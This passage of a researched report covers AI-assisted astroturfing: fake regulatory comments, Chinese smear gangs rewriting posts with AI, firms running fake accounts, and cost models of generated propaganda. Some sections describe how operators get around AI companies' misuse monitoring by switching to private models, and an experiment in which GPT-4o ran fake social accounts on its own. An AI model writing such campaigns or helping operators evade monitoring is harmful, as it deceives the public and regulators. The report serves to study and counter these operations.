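An agency can group similar comments without excluding anyone. Software would sort the 12,000 retirement comments into five piles, and an official could read one comment from each pile and note how many the pile contained. The official still would not know which of the people named had agreed. If the agency then posts only one comment from each pile, people can no longer search the docket for their own names, and those whose names were misused may never find out.

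The British department instead removed suspicious responses after the consultation had closed. This placed no burden on honest respondents, but they have to trust officials who discarded 90,000 responses, nearly all of which opposed a government plan, without publishing the records. The department has a reason for secrecy, since a full account of its method would help the next campaign. It could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent statistician inspect the records in confidence.

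#### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed many of these problems in Recommendation 2021-1, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It encouraged agencies to use software that finds duplicates and said they could post a single example of identical comments. It advised them to explain when they do this and to consider that people want to confirm their own comments arrived. It also supported the use of CAPTCHAs or similar tests.

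The conference advises agencies to let people whose names were falsely attached to comments ask, even after the deadline, to have the comment or their name removed. Victims of the false net neutrality comments, such as Sarah Reeves, had no such option. The advice is not binding, and it leaves open how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

One part of the conference's advice is now outdated. It advised agencies to flag comments they identify as computer-generated, or store them separately, and to record in the docket that they have done so. In 2021, few ordinary people used a language model to write to the government. An agency that followed this advice today could separate out an honest comment that a gymnastics coach had asked a chatbot to tidy up, while leaving the templates with dead people's names in the main file.

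On 26 October 2026 the conference asked the public for comments on how agencies process comments. Marcum and Paine published their figures partly to help people respond. They found that dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common. Most proposals still attract few comments, so agencies could leave most dockets open to anyone and add confirmation emails or other checks only when comments start to rise sharply.

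## Smear campaigns against companies, and firms that sell fake opinion

No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a company paying for generated text to attack a rival, though companies attacked online sometimes suspect a competitor. Such a case would have to involve fake speakers, text written by a language model, and payment by a competitor. Several cases have the first two elements, but the person who paid is unknown or was not a competitor. Lerman and colleagues suggested in their Trustpilot study that businesses use new models to attack one another, but they did not identify any attacker. Unreported cases may exist, particularly in China, where carmakers have sued many of their online critics.

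### "Black PR" against Chinese carmakers

"Black PR" is a Chinese term for paid or fabricated bad publicity about a company. The people who spread it through large numbers of accounts are called a "water army". Carmakers complain of clients who hire marketing accounts to publish negative articles and a water army to flood the comments. In April 2024, Li Xiang, the chief executive of Li Auto, accused a Japanese carmaker of doing both (Internet Info Agency, 2026). A manager at Dongfeng Nissan replied that the company had always kept to industry standards. The accusation remains unproved and did not concern AI. VOI's *China Cracks Down on Online Defamation Network* (2026) mentions reports that several carmakers spread negative information about competitors on social media.

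Police in the city of Yantai investigated an apparent smear campaign in which thousands of accounts attacked Xiaomi, Huawei, Li Auto and other brands. Some of the victims thought a competitor or an extortionist was responsible. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a Chinese legal newspaper, police found that the money came from the platforms, which pay accounts more when their articles attract more readers. One couple with experience in online media wrote articles meant to cause arguments and received more than 50 such payments, about 1.8 million yuan ($265,000) in total.

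The gangs used AI tools to rewrite real people's posts. One driver had joked that switching to a Li Auto had given them a strange illness, the urge to charge the car every day to save petrol. The rewritten version kept the opening but followed it with a complaint that the next model would add massage seats and a fridge while keeping the old battery. A police officer said the tools could turn one post into several articles with different angles, structures and wording, at practically no cost. One gang published its articles through more than 8,000 personal accounts bought in bulk, some without the registered owner's knowledge.

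This was astroturfing because organised writers posed as independent car owners, but no client had commissioned it. The police contrasted it with older cases in which water armies charged for posting or deleting articles, or extorted money from their victims.

Two people in Shanghai ran a similar business with over 4,000 accounts, five computers and three virtual servers. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) lists Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among their targets. According to Internet Info Agency, their software could rewrite more than 100 articles in five minutes. At that speed, the roughly 700,000 pieces they published would have taken about 24 days of computer time. The articles received 80 million views, or about 114 each, and earned just over 80,000 yuan ($12,000):

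80,000 yuan ÷ 700,000 articles = about 0.11 yuan per article (less than 2 US cents)

That was too little to pay human writers, so this business, unlike the net neutrality campaign, depended on cheap generated text.

#### Arrests and compensation

Yantai police arrested 12 people, and the Shanghai pair face a charge of illegal business operations. Internet Info Agency reports that by late March 2026, Shanghai police had handled 50 cases of online rumours about companies that year, involving 69 people. That total is not limited to cases involving generated text. In January, China's internet regulator and industry ministry announced penalties for accounts that had smeared carmakers on several large platforms, according to MLex's *China targets auto-sector online misconduct in social media crackdown* (2026).

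Carmakers have also won compensation from the people behind individual accounts. China EV Home's *CCTV Reveals Online Smear Networks Against BYD, GWM and Xpeng* (2025) describes one of the smaller awards, which went to Xpeng.

| Company or brand | What the account published | Compensation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | False and disparaging content | 5 million yuan ($740,000) | Internet Info Agency |
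| BYD | Misleading claims about a car's fuel consumption | 2.01 million yuan ($300,000) | VOI |
| Harmony Intelligent Mobility | Insults and statements far from the facts | 1.5 million yuan ($220,000) | Internet Info Agency |
| Zunjie | Exaggerated and defamatory claims about its S800 | 300,000 yuan ($44,000) | Internet Info Agency |
| Xpeng | False claims about batteries and warranties, and vulgar AI-generated videos | 100,000 yuan ($14,000) | China EV Home |

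Xpeng's case, which produced the smallest award, is the only one in which generated material clearly played a part. The rulings for Xiaomi, Harmony and Zunjie came from courts of first instance.

MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that a Beijing court held people who publish generated content responsible for checking that it is accurate. The defendant had spread an AI-generated video about a livestreaming company and argued that AI had created it. The court ordered a public apology.

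Another case rests on less evidence. In January 2026 the makers of the Deepal S07 threatened to sue over what they called AI-generated black PR, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Deepal S07, Company Vows Legal Action* (2026). Their accusation alone does not establish that AI wrote the articles.

### Extortion with bad reviews

Some attackers get their money from the company they smear. According to China EV Home's summary of a report by CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, some accounts create bad publicity about carmakers and then ask the carmakers to pay for "cooperation" or "post removal".

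A carmaker can afford to refuse and sue. Small businesses are more vulnerable to this tactic, because a few bad reviews can change their ratings. Suppose a café has 40 reviews with an average of 4.8 stars, and an extortionist adds ten one-star reviews:

(40 × 4.8 + 10 × 1) ÷ 50 = 4.04

The same ten reviews would lower the average of a restaurant with 4,000 reviews only from 4.80 to 4.79. The extortionist can offer to delete the reviews for less than the café expects to lose in sales.

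One-star ratings need no words, so extortion of this kind does not require a language model. But a model could add believable details about cold soup or a rude waiter, which might make the website slower to remove the reviews. Readers in the experiment by Meng and colleagues were also worse at recognising generated complaints than generated praise.

Extortionists have to contact the victim and say where to send the money, which can make them easier to identify than secret competitors. If the café owner keeps the message and payment details, these are much better evidence of who is responsible than anything in the reviews. Paying may not end the problem, because the same person can post new reviews the following month.

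### The dispute over Cracker Barrel's logo

In August 2025 Cracker Barrel, a country-style American restaurant chain, dropped the old man leaning against a barrel from its logo. Angry posts followed, and the company's share price fell. Three groups of analysts estimated how much of the anger was fake. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports an estimate by the monitoring company PeakMetrics. Cyabra's *Cracker Barrel Backlash Amplified by Fake Profiles* gives another company's figures, and investingLive (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal article about consultants Cracker Barrel hired.

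| Analysts | What they examined | Share they considered fake or automated |
|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours | Nearly half of the posts |
| Cyabra | Profiles that took part in the conversation | 21% of the profiles |
| Cracker Barrel's consultants | Online criticism in the days after the announcement | 32–37% of the activity |

These estimates measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. If 21 percent of the profiles were fake and each posted nearly four times as often as a real one, fake profiles would account for half of the posts. But nobody had identified the owners of the accounts the analysts were judging, and an angry customer who posts the same slogan thirty times in a day can look a lot like a bot. The estimates are hard to assess without knowing how often each method misclassifies real people as bots.

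The analysts and their client also had an interest in the result. PeakMetrics and Cyabra sell this kind of monitoring, and Cyabra's web page offers the full report to readers who fill in a form. It was better for Cracker Barrel if the criticism came from bots rather than customers.

Cyabra also describes "a direct correlation" between the fake profiles and a 10.5 percent fall in the share price between 20 and 22 August, which it values at about $100 million. However, investors could have been reacting to the logo itself, to real complaints or to the news coverage, all of which came at about the same time. Cyabra counted 4.45 million "potential views" of the fake profiles' posts but only 3,268 responses from genuine profiles, about one for every 1,360 potential views.

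Some of the critics were certainly real, including President Trump. He wrote on 26 August that the company should restore the old logo, and its shares rose by as much as 6.3 percent after the post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). The company announced the same day that it would drop the new logo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025).

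Even if half of the posts came from bots, that would not show that another restaurant chain paid for them. The Wall Street Journal article says ideological, activist and state-backed groups are drawn to such controversies. People who earn money from attention, like the gangs in Yantai, would also have a reason to join in. The estimates also do not show that a language model wrote the posts, since a simple program can repeat a hashtag such as #BoycottCrackerBarrel.

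### Firms that run fake accounts for clients

The companies that make language models have better evidence of generated text, because they can see what their users asked for. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since 2024. An early one, *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), covers STOIC, an Israeli political consultancy. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) covers Comm&Sense, a marketing firm in the Philippines. In April 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a service with several clients (The Hacker News, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, a Turkish technology company and a marketer in Kenya.

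| Firm | Client | What the model did | Accounts | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC | Reportedly an Israeli ministry | Wrote articles, comments and profiles of invented people | 510 on Facebook, 32 on Instagram | About 2,000 Instagram followers |
| Comm&Sense | Not named | Suggested themes, wrote comments and sales pitches | Five TikTok channels and dozens of commenters | At most nine likes, shares or replies per comment |
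| Unnamed service | Unknown | Wrote comments and decided when to comment, like or share | 100 on Facebook and X | Interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| LKM Company, France | Unknown | Wrote and rewrote news articles | About 70 websites and over 320 X accounts | Little sign of real readers |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | None confirmed | Built software to run accounts, rewrote news and invented accusations | About 1,000 on X | No sign of spread to real communities |
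| Kenyan marketer | Unknown | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Not stated | None found outside the network |

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that the figures for STOIC come from Meta, which removed the accounts. The unnamed service's "tens of thousands" is the number of people its accounts interacted with, which is weak evidence of how many changed their minds.

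#### Political clients

Reporters have named a client for only one firm in the table, STOIC. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs paid STOIC $2 million to influence American lawmakers and public opinion on the war in Gaza, according to Michigan Public (2024). The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied such reports. Such a contract would not obviously explain why STOIC's accounts also praised Israel's trade union federation and attacked India's ruling party. Some accounts switched from one of these subjects to another, which could mean the firm was reusing them for different clients. STOIC's website advertised its text generator to campaign teams and public relations companies, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers political influence operations around the world*.

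The firm Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write comments of up to ten words that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte. It posted thousands of them, some under videos on its own TikTok channels. OpenAI presumes that the firm had a client but does not name one. Comm&Sense had not responded to the Inquirer's questions when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

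The unnamed service worked on at least four campaigns, which served European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Anthropic considered the campaigns consistent with the work of states, although a company could also have wanted a campaign like this one.

LKM had Claude rewrite real news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its coverage suggested that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were. In September 2025, LKM's supposedly independent websites published almost identical articles on that conflict within three minutes, which revealed that the sites were connected.

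BBS Bilisim may not have had a client. It built a system to target voters in Malaysia, asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. The request for views does not show that the prime minister paid for them or knew about them, since a supplier might do such work to impress a potential customer.

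Governments can also hire private companies for this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write comments that blamed data centres for high electricity bills.

#### Attacks on businesses

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a paid smear of a company. The Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone had published an article about Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom police in Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Fake accounts then accused the magazine of bad journalism in comments under its posts about music. ChatGPT had written the comments, and part of the operation was connected to a for-hire operator in Pakistan. The operator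 had instructions to have each fake account post 20 times a day.

The campaign used fake speakers and generated text, and someone was probably paying the operator. But most of its output praised Rudnev or attacked the Argentinian courts, so the client was more likely a supporter of Rudnev than a competing magazine. The comments attracted little attention, though regional news websites published some of the campaign's articles.

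Another campaign targeted OpenAI. Beginning in late 2025, fake accounts on X claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were false and that its own models do not appear to have written the posts. It connects the accounts to a network of Chinese origin because they shared and amplified one another's posts. Although it was the target, OpenAI did not exaggerate the effect, and reported that the claims had not spread beyond X.

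A Chinese network had attacked other foreign companies in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. Its fake accounts criticised Lynas Rare Earths over a planned plant in Texas, and later criticised two North American rare-earth companies. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that its operators wanted to harm companies challenging China's dominance of the rare-earths market. The motive was partly commercial, but Meta has linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, not to a mining company.

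#### Why so few people saw the posts

Using a model to write posts does not give an account followers. OpenAI describes how a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827. The tweets were not identical, but they came from the same prompt, so the difference in followers more likely explains the gap in views.

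The same user worked on a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of accounts to amplify messages. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year and included organising people and events in Africa. OpenAI found no sign that Rybar had carried out that part of the plan.

### Recommendations from invented customers

Firms that produce political messages can use the same methods for products. A minority of what ChatGPT wrote for Comm&Sense was commercial marketing material, though OpenAI does not say that any of it appeared under false names.

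The Kenyan marketer's work is a clearer example of commercial astroturfing. The marketer used the same template to produce apparently spontaneous praise for the country's energy minister and tweets for retail brands. Claude turned a promotional message into posts that looked as if ordinary people had written them, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic does not name the brands or say whether they had ordered the tweets or knew how the marketer produced them.

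*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two providers of generative AI services had mass-produced fake posts endorsing products on a major social media platform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in China found this to be unfair competition and ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan ($14,723), just over a quarter of the maximum American penalty for a single fake review.

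Fake recommendations may be even harder to recognise on a discussion forum such as Reddit than on a shopping website. Amazon can label a reviewer as a buyer, but when someone on a forum asks which vacuum cleaner to get, readers usually can't tell whether the person who answers has ever owned one.

### What the AI companies cannot see

A company that makes language models can see only how people use its own models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this only from that request. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own machines.

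Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that within a year such groups would run their models locally, where AI companies could not observe them. The 2026 reports show that many groups still use ChatGPT and Claude, but cannot show how many have stopped.

Sharing information helps AI companies find operators who move from one service to another. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, no company can see that use and pass on a tip.

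The AI companies also know less about what happens after the text is written. Anthropic says its view of an operation ends once the operation goes live, so it relies on outside research to estimate the audience. It often closes accounts before a campaign has had time to grow, which makes the average campaign look less effective than it might have been. Anthropic also describes its published cases as the "most notable and novel" it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common paid campaigns are.

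Commercial campaigns are probably the easiest to miss. A request for fifty cheerful posts about a shoe shop looks like ordinary advertising work. The deception begins when someone publishes the posts under fifty names, which the AI company may never see. A request for fifty complaints about a competing shop would look more suspicious, but the company still couldn't tell from the prompt who was paying. Anthropic's definition of influence operations mentions political, civic and public discourse, so its investigators may be more likely to notice a fake voter than a fake customer.

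## How much text generation saves compared with human writers

Text generation can cut the cost of writing a fake opinion by more than half if a person checks the results, and almost eliminate it if nobody does. But writing is often a small part of the total cost. In the examples below, the total saving ranges from about 3 percent for an Amazon review with a refunded purchase to almost 90 percent for a social media account that software also runs. Most of these figures are estimates, because no public study appears to have compared an astroturfing campaign's labour costs before and after it adopted a language model.

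### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model saves money for an organisation that spreads propaganda through short social media posts. A simplified version needs five quantities:

- *w* is a writer's hourly wage.
- *L* is the number of posts the writer produces in an hour.
- *c* is the cost of generating one post.
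- *a* is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and check a post than write one.
- *p* is the share of generated posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

A human-written post costs *w*/*L*. A generated post costs *c* to produce and *w*/(*aL*) to check. If only a share *p* of the posts are usable, the organisation has to generate and check 1/*p* of them for each one it publishes:

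cost of a usable generated post = (*c* + *w*/(*aL*)) ÷ *p*

Generation saves money when this is less than *w*/*L*. Multiplying both sides by *p* and dividing by *w*/*L* gives the break-even point:

*p* > 1/*a* + *cL*/*w*

The last term is usually tiny because generating a post costs far less than paying someone to write it. If checking a post is five times as fast as writing one, using the model saves money once slightly more than one post in five is usable.

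Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports on Russian troll farms, offices where people write propaganda posts for pay. Musser assumed that people can check a post 2 to 10 times as fast as they can write one, a range taken from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. Musser estimated from 10,000 random combinations of these values that a human-written post costs 44 cents on average and that a model breaks even when 25 percent of its posts are usable. In 95 percent of the combinations, the break-even point was between 12 and 51 percent.

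When three-quarters of the generated posts were usable, the text cost about two-thirds less than it would with human writers. That would save $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, with a 95 percent range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure, because wages affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out. The dollar figure combines data from two very different troll farms. The older one paid more and expected only five or six tweets an hour. The newer one, Cyber Front Z, offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour in 2022 and expected 200 comments a shift, or 6 to 14 cents per comment. At that rate, ten million comments would cost at most $1.4 million, so a model could not save $3 million on them.

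Studies of real workers have found smaller savings. Musser cites one in which call centre staff became 14 percent more efficient with a language model, and another in which professionals finished tasks in 37 percent less time. These workers had to answer customers properly or produce work under their own names. Someone who needs a thousand plausible complaints about a phone charger can accept lower quality, so the saving could well be larger, but nobody has measured it.

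### A worked example

Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and produces ten posts an hour, so each post costs $1.00. Checking a generated post takes a fifth as long as writing one, so it costs 20 cents. If half the generated posts are usable, the organisation checks two for each one it publishes. Each usable post then costs about 40 cents, which is 60 percent less than a written one. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The table leaves out the cost of generation, which would add less than a cent to most of the figures.

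| Speed of checking compared with writing | 25% usable | 50% usable | 95% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.53 |
| 5 times as fast | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.21 |
| 10 times as fast | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.11 |

Better models mainly increase the usable share, though even early models did well. In the Medicaid experiment, Weiss kept about half of the generated comments he read. Musser mentions a study of GPT-3 in which 16 of 18 generated articles made the intended point. In the example, each post would still cost 20 cents even if every one were usable, because a person would still be checking them all.

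Cheaper models make almost no difference to this figure, because generating a post already cost very little in 2023. Musser assumed a post of about 40 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. GPT-4 then cost $0.00006 per token, so an unchecked post cost about a quarter of a cent.

Skipping the check therefore saves far more than switching to a cheaper model, but it lets through embarrassing mistakes, such as the app reviews that contained the phrase "I am a language model". In the example, reading one post in ten would cost 2 cents per post and might reveal that a prompt was producing nonsense, but it would miss most individual mistakes.

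The saving grows with the length of the text, because people read much faster than they write. At two cents a word, a content farm would charge $1 for a 50-word review and $10 for a 500-word article. Someone earning $10 an hour and reading 200 words a minute could read a generated 500-word article for about 42 cents. Even if half the articles were useless, each usable one would cost about 91 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, 91 percent less than the content farm would charge. These prices are also illustrative, and a longer article is more likely to contain errors that take time to fix. Still, content farms stand to lose more business to language models than review brokers do, because content farms sell only text.

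### Monitoring by AI companies

An AI company can monitor how people use its model and close the accounts of propagandists. Musser assumed that a worker needs half an hour to two hours to get around each closure. If the propagandists' only alternative were human writers, the company would have to detect about 4 percent of all outputs to make the model not worth using, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 12 percent.

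But propagandists can also download a model and run it privately. In the worked example, suppose 50 percent of the monitored model's posts are usable, compared with 45 percent of the private model's. Switching to the private model would raise the cost of a usable post from 40 to 44 cents. Monitoring can therefore add at most 4 cents to the cost of a usable post, because the organisation would switch if it added more.

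Musser estimated that monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign if the private model were 90 percent as good. The paper also gives an average of $740,000 for two models whose output is usable 75 and 70 percent of the time, but its own formula gives about $100,000 for that pair, so the lower estimate looks more reliable.

Private models have improved since. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that even small models could maintain a consistent persona, and argues that they suit people who want to operate covertly. Monitoring still helps expose campaigns, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports show, but it does little to raise their cost.

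### What accounts and engagement cost

Most websites text a code to a new user's phone. Suppliers with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the suppliers' prices. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 websites and apps, according to the paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

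In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 with a Russian phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.26 with an American one. It cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. The worldwide average for an Amazon account was $0.12. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked over 90 percent of the time.

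People can also buy ready-made accounts, or pay for likes and comments from accounts that someone else runs. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest purchasing experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. From September to November 2025, the team bought engagement for 126 posts it had created on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views.

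The report puts the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per like, comment, share or view. It gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The advertising test gives a clearer price for comments, with 17,442 bought for €121, or 0.7 cents each. That is roughly a tenth of what Cyber Front Z paid its writers per comment, and it includes the accounts and the posting. An earlier study, which the University of Cambridge also cites, found that €10 bought about 200 comments in 2022, or 5 cents each.

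Five weeks after the team bought the accounts, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4 percent of them, up from 13 percent in 2024. X had removed 82 percent and TikTok only 4 percent. A new X account cost 1.3 cents, so if X generally removed bought accounts at this rate, each remaining account would cost about 7 cents. Replacing so many accounts is a nuisance for the operator, but 7 cents is still much less than the price of a human-written post.

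### What brokers charge for reviews

Reviews that appear to come from customers are far more expensive. ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews* covers a lawsuit over BuyAmzReviewsVotes.com, which allegedly sold "verified purchase" reviews. *Amazon Exposes Paid Review Pricing in New Lawsuit*, a summary by the marketing agency beBOLD Digital, reports the site's price list. Legal Dive gives the prices from Amazon's complaint against Bigboostup.com. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* found much lower prices in about 2022 for reviews that need no purchase.

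| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for an Amazon account | $0.12 | University of Cambridge |
| Facebook account | €0.086 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| Comment on a social media advertisement | €0.007 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| "Helpful" vote on an Amazon review | From $0.55 | beBOLD Digital |
| Review on Facebook, Google or Trustpilot | From £4 | Which? |
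| Amazon star rating without text | From $18 | beBOLD Digital |
| Amazon "verified" review with text | $30, or $25 for more than 100 | beBOLD Digital |
| Amazon review from Bigboostup.com | $60, or $53.60 each for 50 | Legal Dive |

BuyAmzReviewsVotes.com charged $18 for a rating without text and $7 to $12 more for a written review. Writing the review may account for some of the difference, but a written review is also worth more to the seller, so the broker can charge more for it. A broker who got the text for free would still have most of the costs of providing the rating.

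Brokers that recruit real customers charge much smaller fees. EcomCrew paid $5 plus the price of the product when its writers bought reviews for themselves. The My Wife Quit Her Job podcast episode *How Amazon Sellers Are Still Gaming Reviews Without Getting Banned* gives the same fee for 2026, but its guest, Dave Bryant, is from EcomCrew, so the two sources are not independent.

### The saving on a whole fake opinion

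#### An Amazon review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), which followed the Facebook trade, also calculates what a review costs the seller, using the example of a $25 product that costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the recruited reviewer's $25 but gets most of it back from Amazon as proceeds of the sale. The seller loses the $15 product and about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission, or about $19.37 in total.

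The recruit isn't paid separately for writing the review, so a language model may save the seller nothing. If the seller instead paid someone $1.00 to write it, the total would be $20.37. Generating and checking the text for 40 cents would reduce that to $19.77, a saving of 3 percent. Without the check, the saving would be 5 percent.

Such a small saving would hardly affect a seller's decision. Each ordinary sale of this product earns $8 after Amazon's commission, so two or three extra sales cover the cost of the review. Attacking a competitor in the same way costs more, because the attacker has to buy the competitor's product at full price and the competitor keeps the money.

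The saving is larger when no one has to buy anything. If writing accounted for £1 of the £4 cost of a Trustpilot review, generating and checking the text instead would save 15 percent of the total, and skipping the check would raise the saving to nearly 25 percent.

#### A comment to a regulator

The net neutrality campaign paid about 49 cents per comment, almost none of it for writing. Paying a person $1.00 to write each comment individually would have raised the total to $1.49. With generated text, the total would have been 89 cents if someone checked each comment, a saving of 40 percent, or 49 cents if no one did, a saving of 67 percent.

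But the campaign actually used templates and copied statements, so a language model would have saved it almost nothing.

#### A social media persona

A persona is an invented person who posts for months or years. Suppose one posts ten times a week, or 520 times a year, and paying a human to write those posts costs $520. Someone also spends an hour a week choosing conversations to join, reading replies and posting, which costs another $520 a year. The accounts cost about $2, including a few replacements.

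The table combines the three examples. Its text prices come from the worked example, and it leaves out the risk of fines and lawsuits.

| | All costs except text | With human text | Generated and checked | Generated, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review | $19.37 | $20.37 | $19.77 (saves 3%) | $19.37 (saves 5%) |
| Comment to a regulator | $0.49 | $1.49 | $0.89 (saves 40%) | $0.49 (saves 67%) |
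| Persona for a year | $522 | $1,042 | $730 (saves 30%) | $523 (saves 50%) |

Percentage savings also understate the effect of text generation when human writing would have been too expensive to attempt. Two people in Shanghai, for example, earned less than 2 US cents per article on carmakers, which is too little to pay a human writer.

### Benefits besides cheaper writing

Musser's model compares the costs of human-written and generated posts as if both were equally useful. Generated posts could be worth more to a campaign, and might then be good value even where they save little on writing costs.

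#### Variety

The varied wording of generated text makes a campaign harder to recognise. This could matter more than the price of the text, because money spent on a review is wasted if the website deletes it. Suppose a review costs $20 and half stay up, so each surviving review costs $40. If varied wording raised the share that stays up to 60 percent, the cost per surviving review would fall to $33.33, a saving of 17 percent. That increase is an assumption, and websites also check accounts and purchases, which varied wording doesn't disguise.

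Operators do not always produce varied text either. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined a real propaganda campaign whose articles repeated one another and sometimes included parts of the instructions to the model, so the operators evidently did not read everything before publishing it. The researchers used these traces as evidence that the text was generated, and concluded that it most likely came from the Llama 3 family of models.

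Varied text is more effective when real people post it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) discusses campaigns in which a model writes a different message for each supporter to publish from their own account. Philip Morris's writing tool worked this way. The paper argues, without measuring the costs, that recruiting supporters costs more than running bots but carries less legal risk, and that thousands of unique messages cost almost nothing.

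#### Foreign languages

Clumsy language has exposed many foreign campaigns, and Musser expected language models to avoid most such mistakes. Fluent output would also let a business hire cheaper staff. If a writer with good English earns $15 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, each post costs $1.50. With a model, and the same assumptions about checking as before, someone earning $3 an hour could produce a usable post for about 12 cents, which is 92 percent less. That worker would still need enough English to recognise a bad post.

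This is a forecast, but sellers who buy fake reviews already want fluent English. He and colleagues traced the sellers of some products in the Facebook sample through US trademark records, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China. These sellers recruited only people in the United States who had a history of reviews on Amazon. The economists note that Amazon is more likely to filter out reviews by cheap foreign workers with limited English. A language model can write fluent English, but the sellers would still need American accounts to post the reviews.

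#### Personalisation

A model can adapt a message to its reader or to the conversation around it. In an analysis for the NATO centre's report, Cyabra found that newer fake accounts place short, relevant comments under popular posts, where many real people will see them. Older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and interacted with one another. If the newer approach works, a campaign needs fewer posts to reach the same audience, but the analysis does not show what the comments cost or how many people they persuaded.

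In the experiment with state legislators, 17.3 percent of human-written letters and 15.4 percent of generated ones received replies. The generated letters were not personalised. At $1.00 per human-written email and 40 cents per generated one, a reply would cost $5.78 with human writers and $2.60 with the model. The model would save 55 percent per reply, compared with 60 percent per email, so its slightly lower reply rate would cancel out very little of the saving.

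*IO Factory* (2026) tests a whole campaign on a simulated population, comparing how opinions change with and without simulated propagandists. The simulation may help researchers study how campaigns develop, but it cannot show how much a real company would save or how many customers it would convince.

#### Agents that run the accounts

AI agents could save much more than text generators because they can take over the hour a week that someone spends running a persona. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to commercial software that posts on social media. Once set up, the system wrote posts, added images, published them on all seven platforms and recorded the results without human help. The team also automated account creation on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately.

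The experiment shows that software can do the posting, but not how much labour it saves, because the researchers did not record how long the setup took or compare the software's work with a human operator's. Publishing prepared topics is also simpler than maintaining a persona that has to answer strangers and stay consistent with its earlier replies. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* concludes that fully automated production of propaganda is already within reach. It also suggests that the personas' consistency could help investigators detect them.

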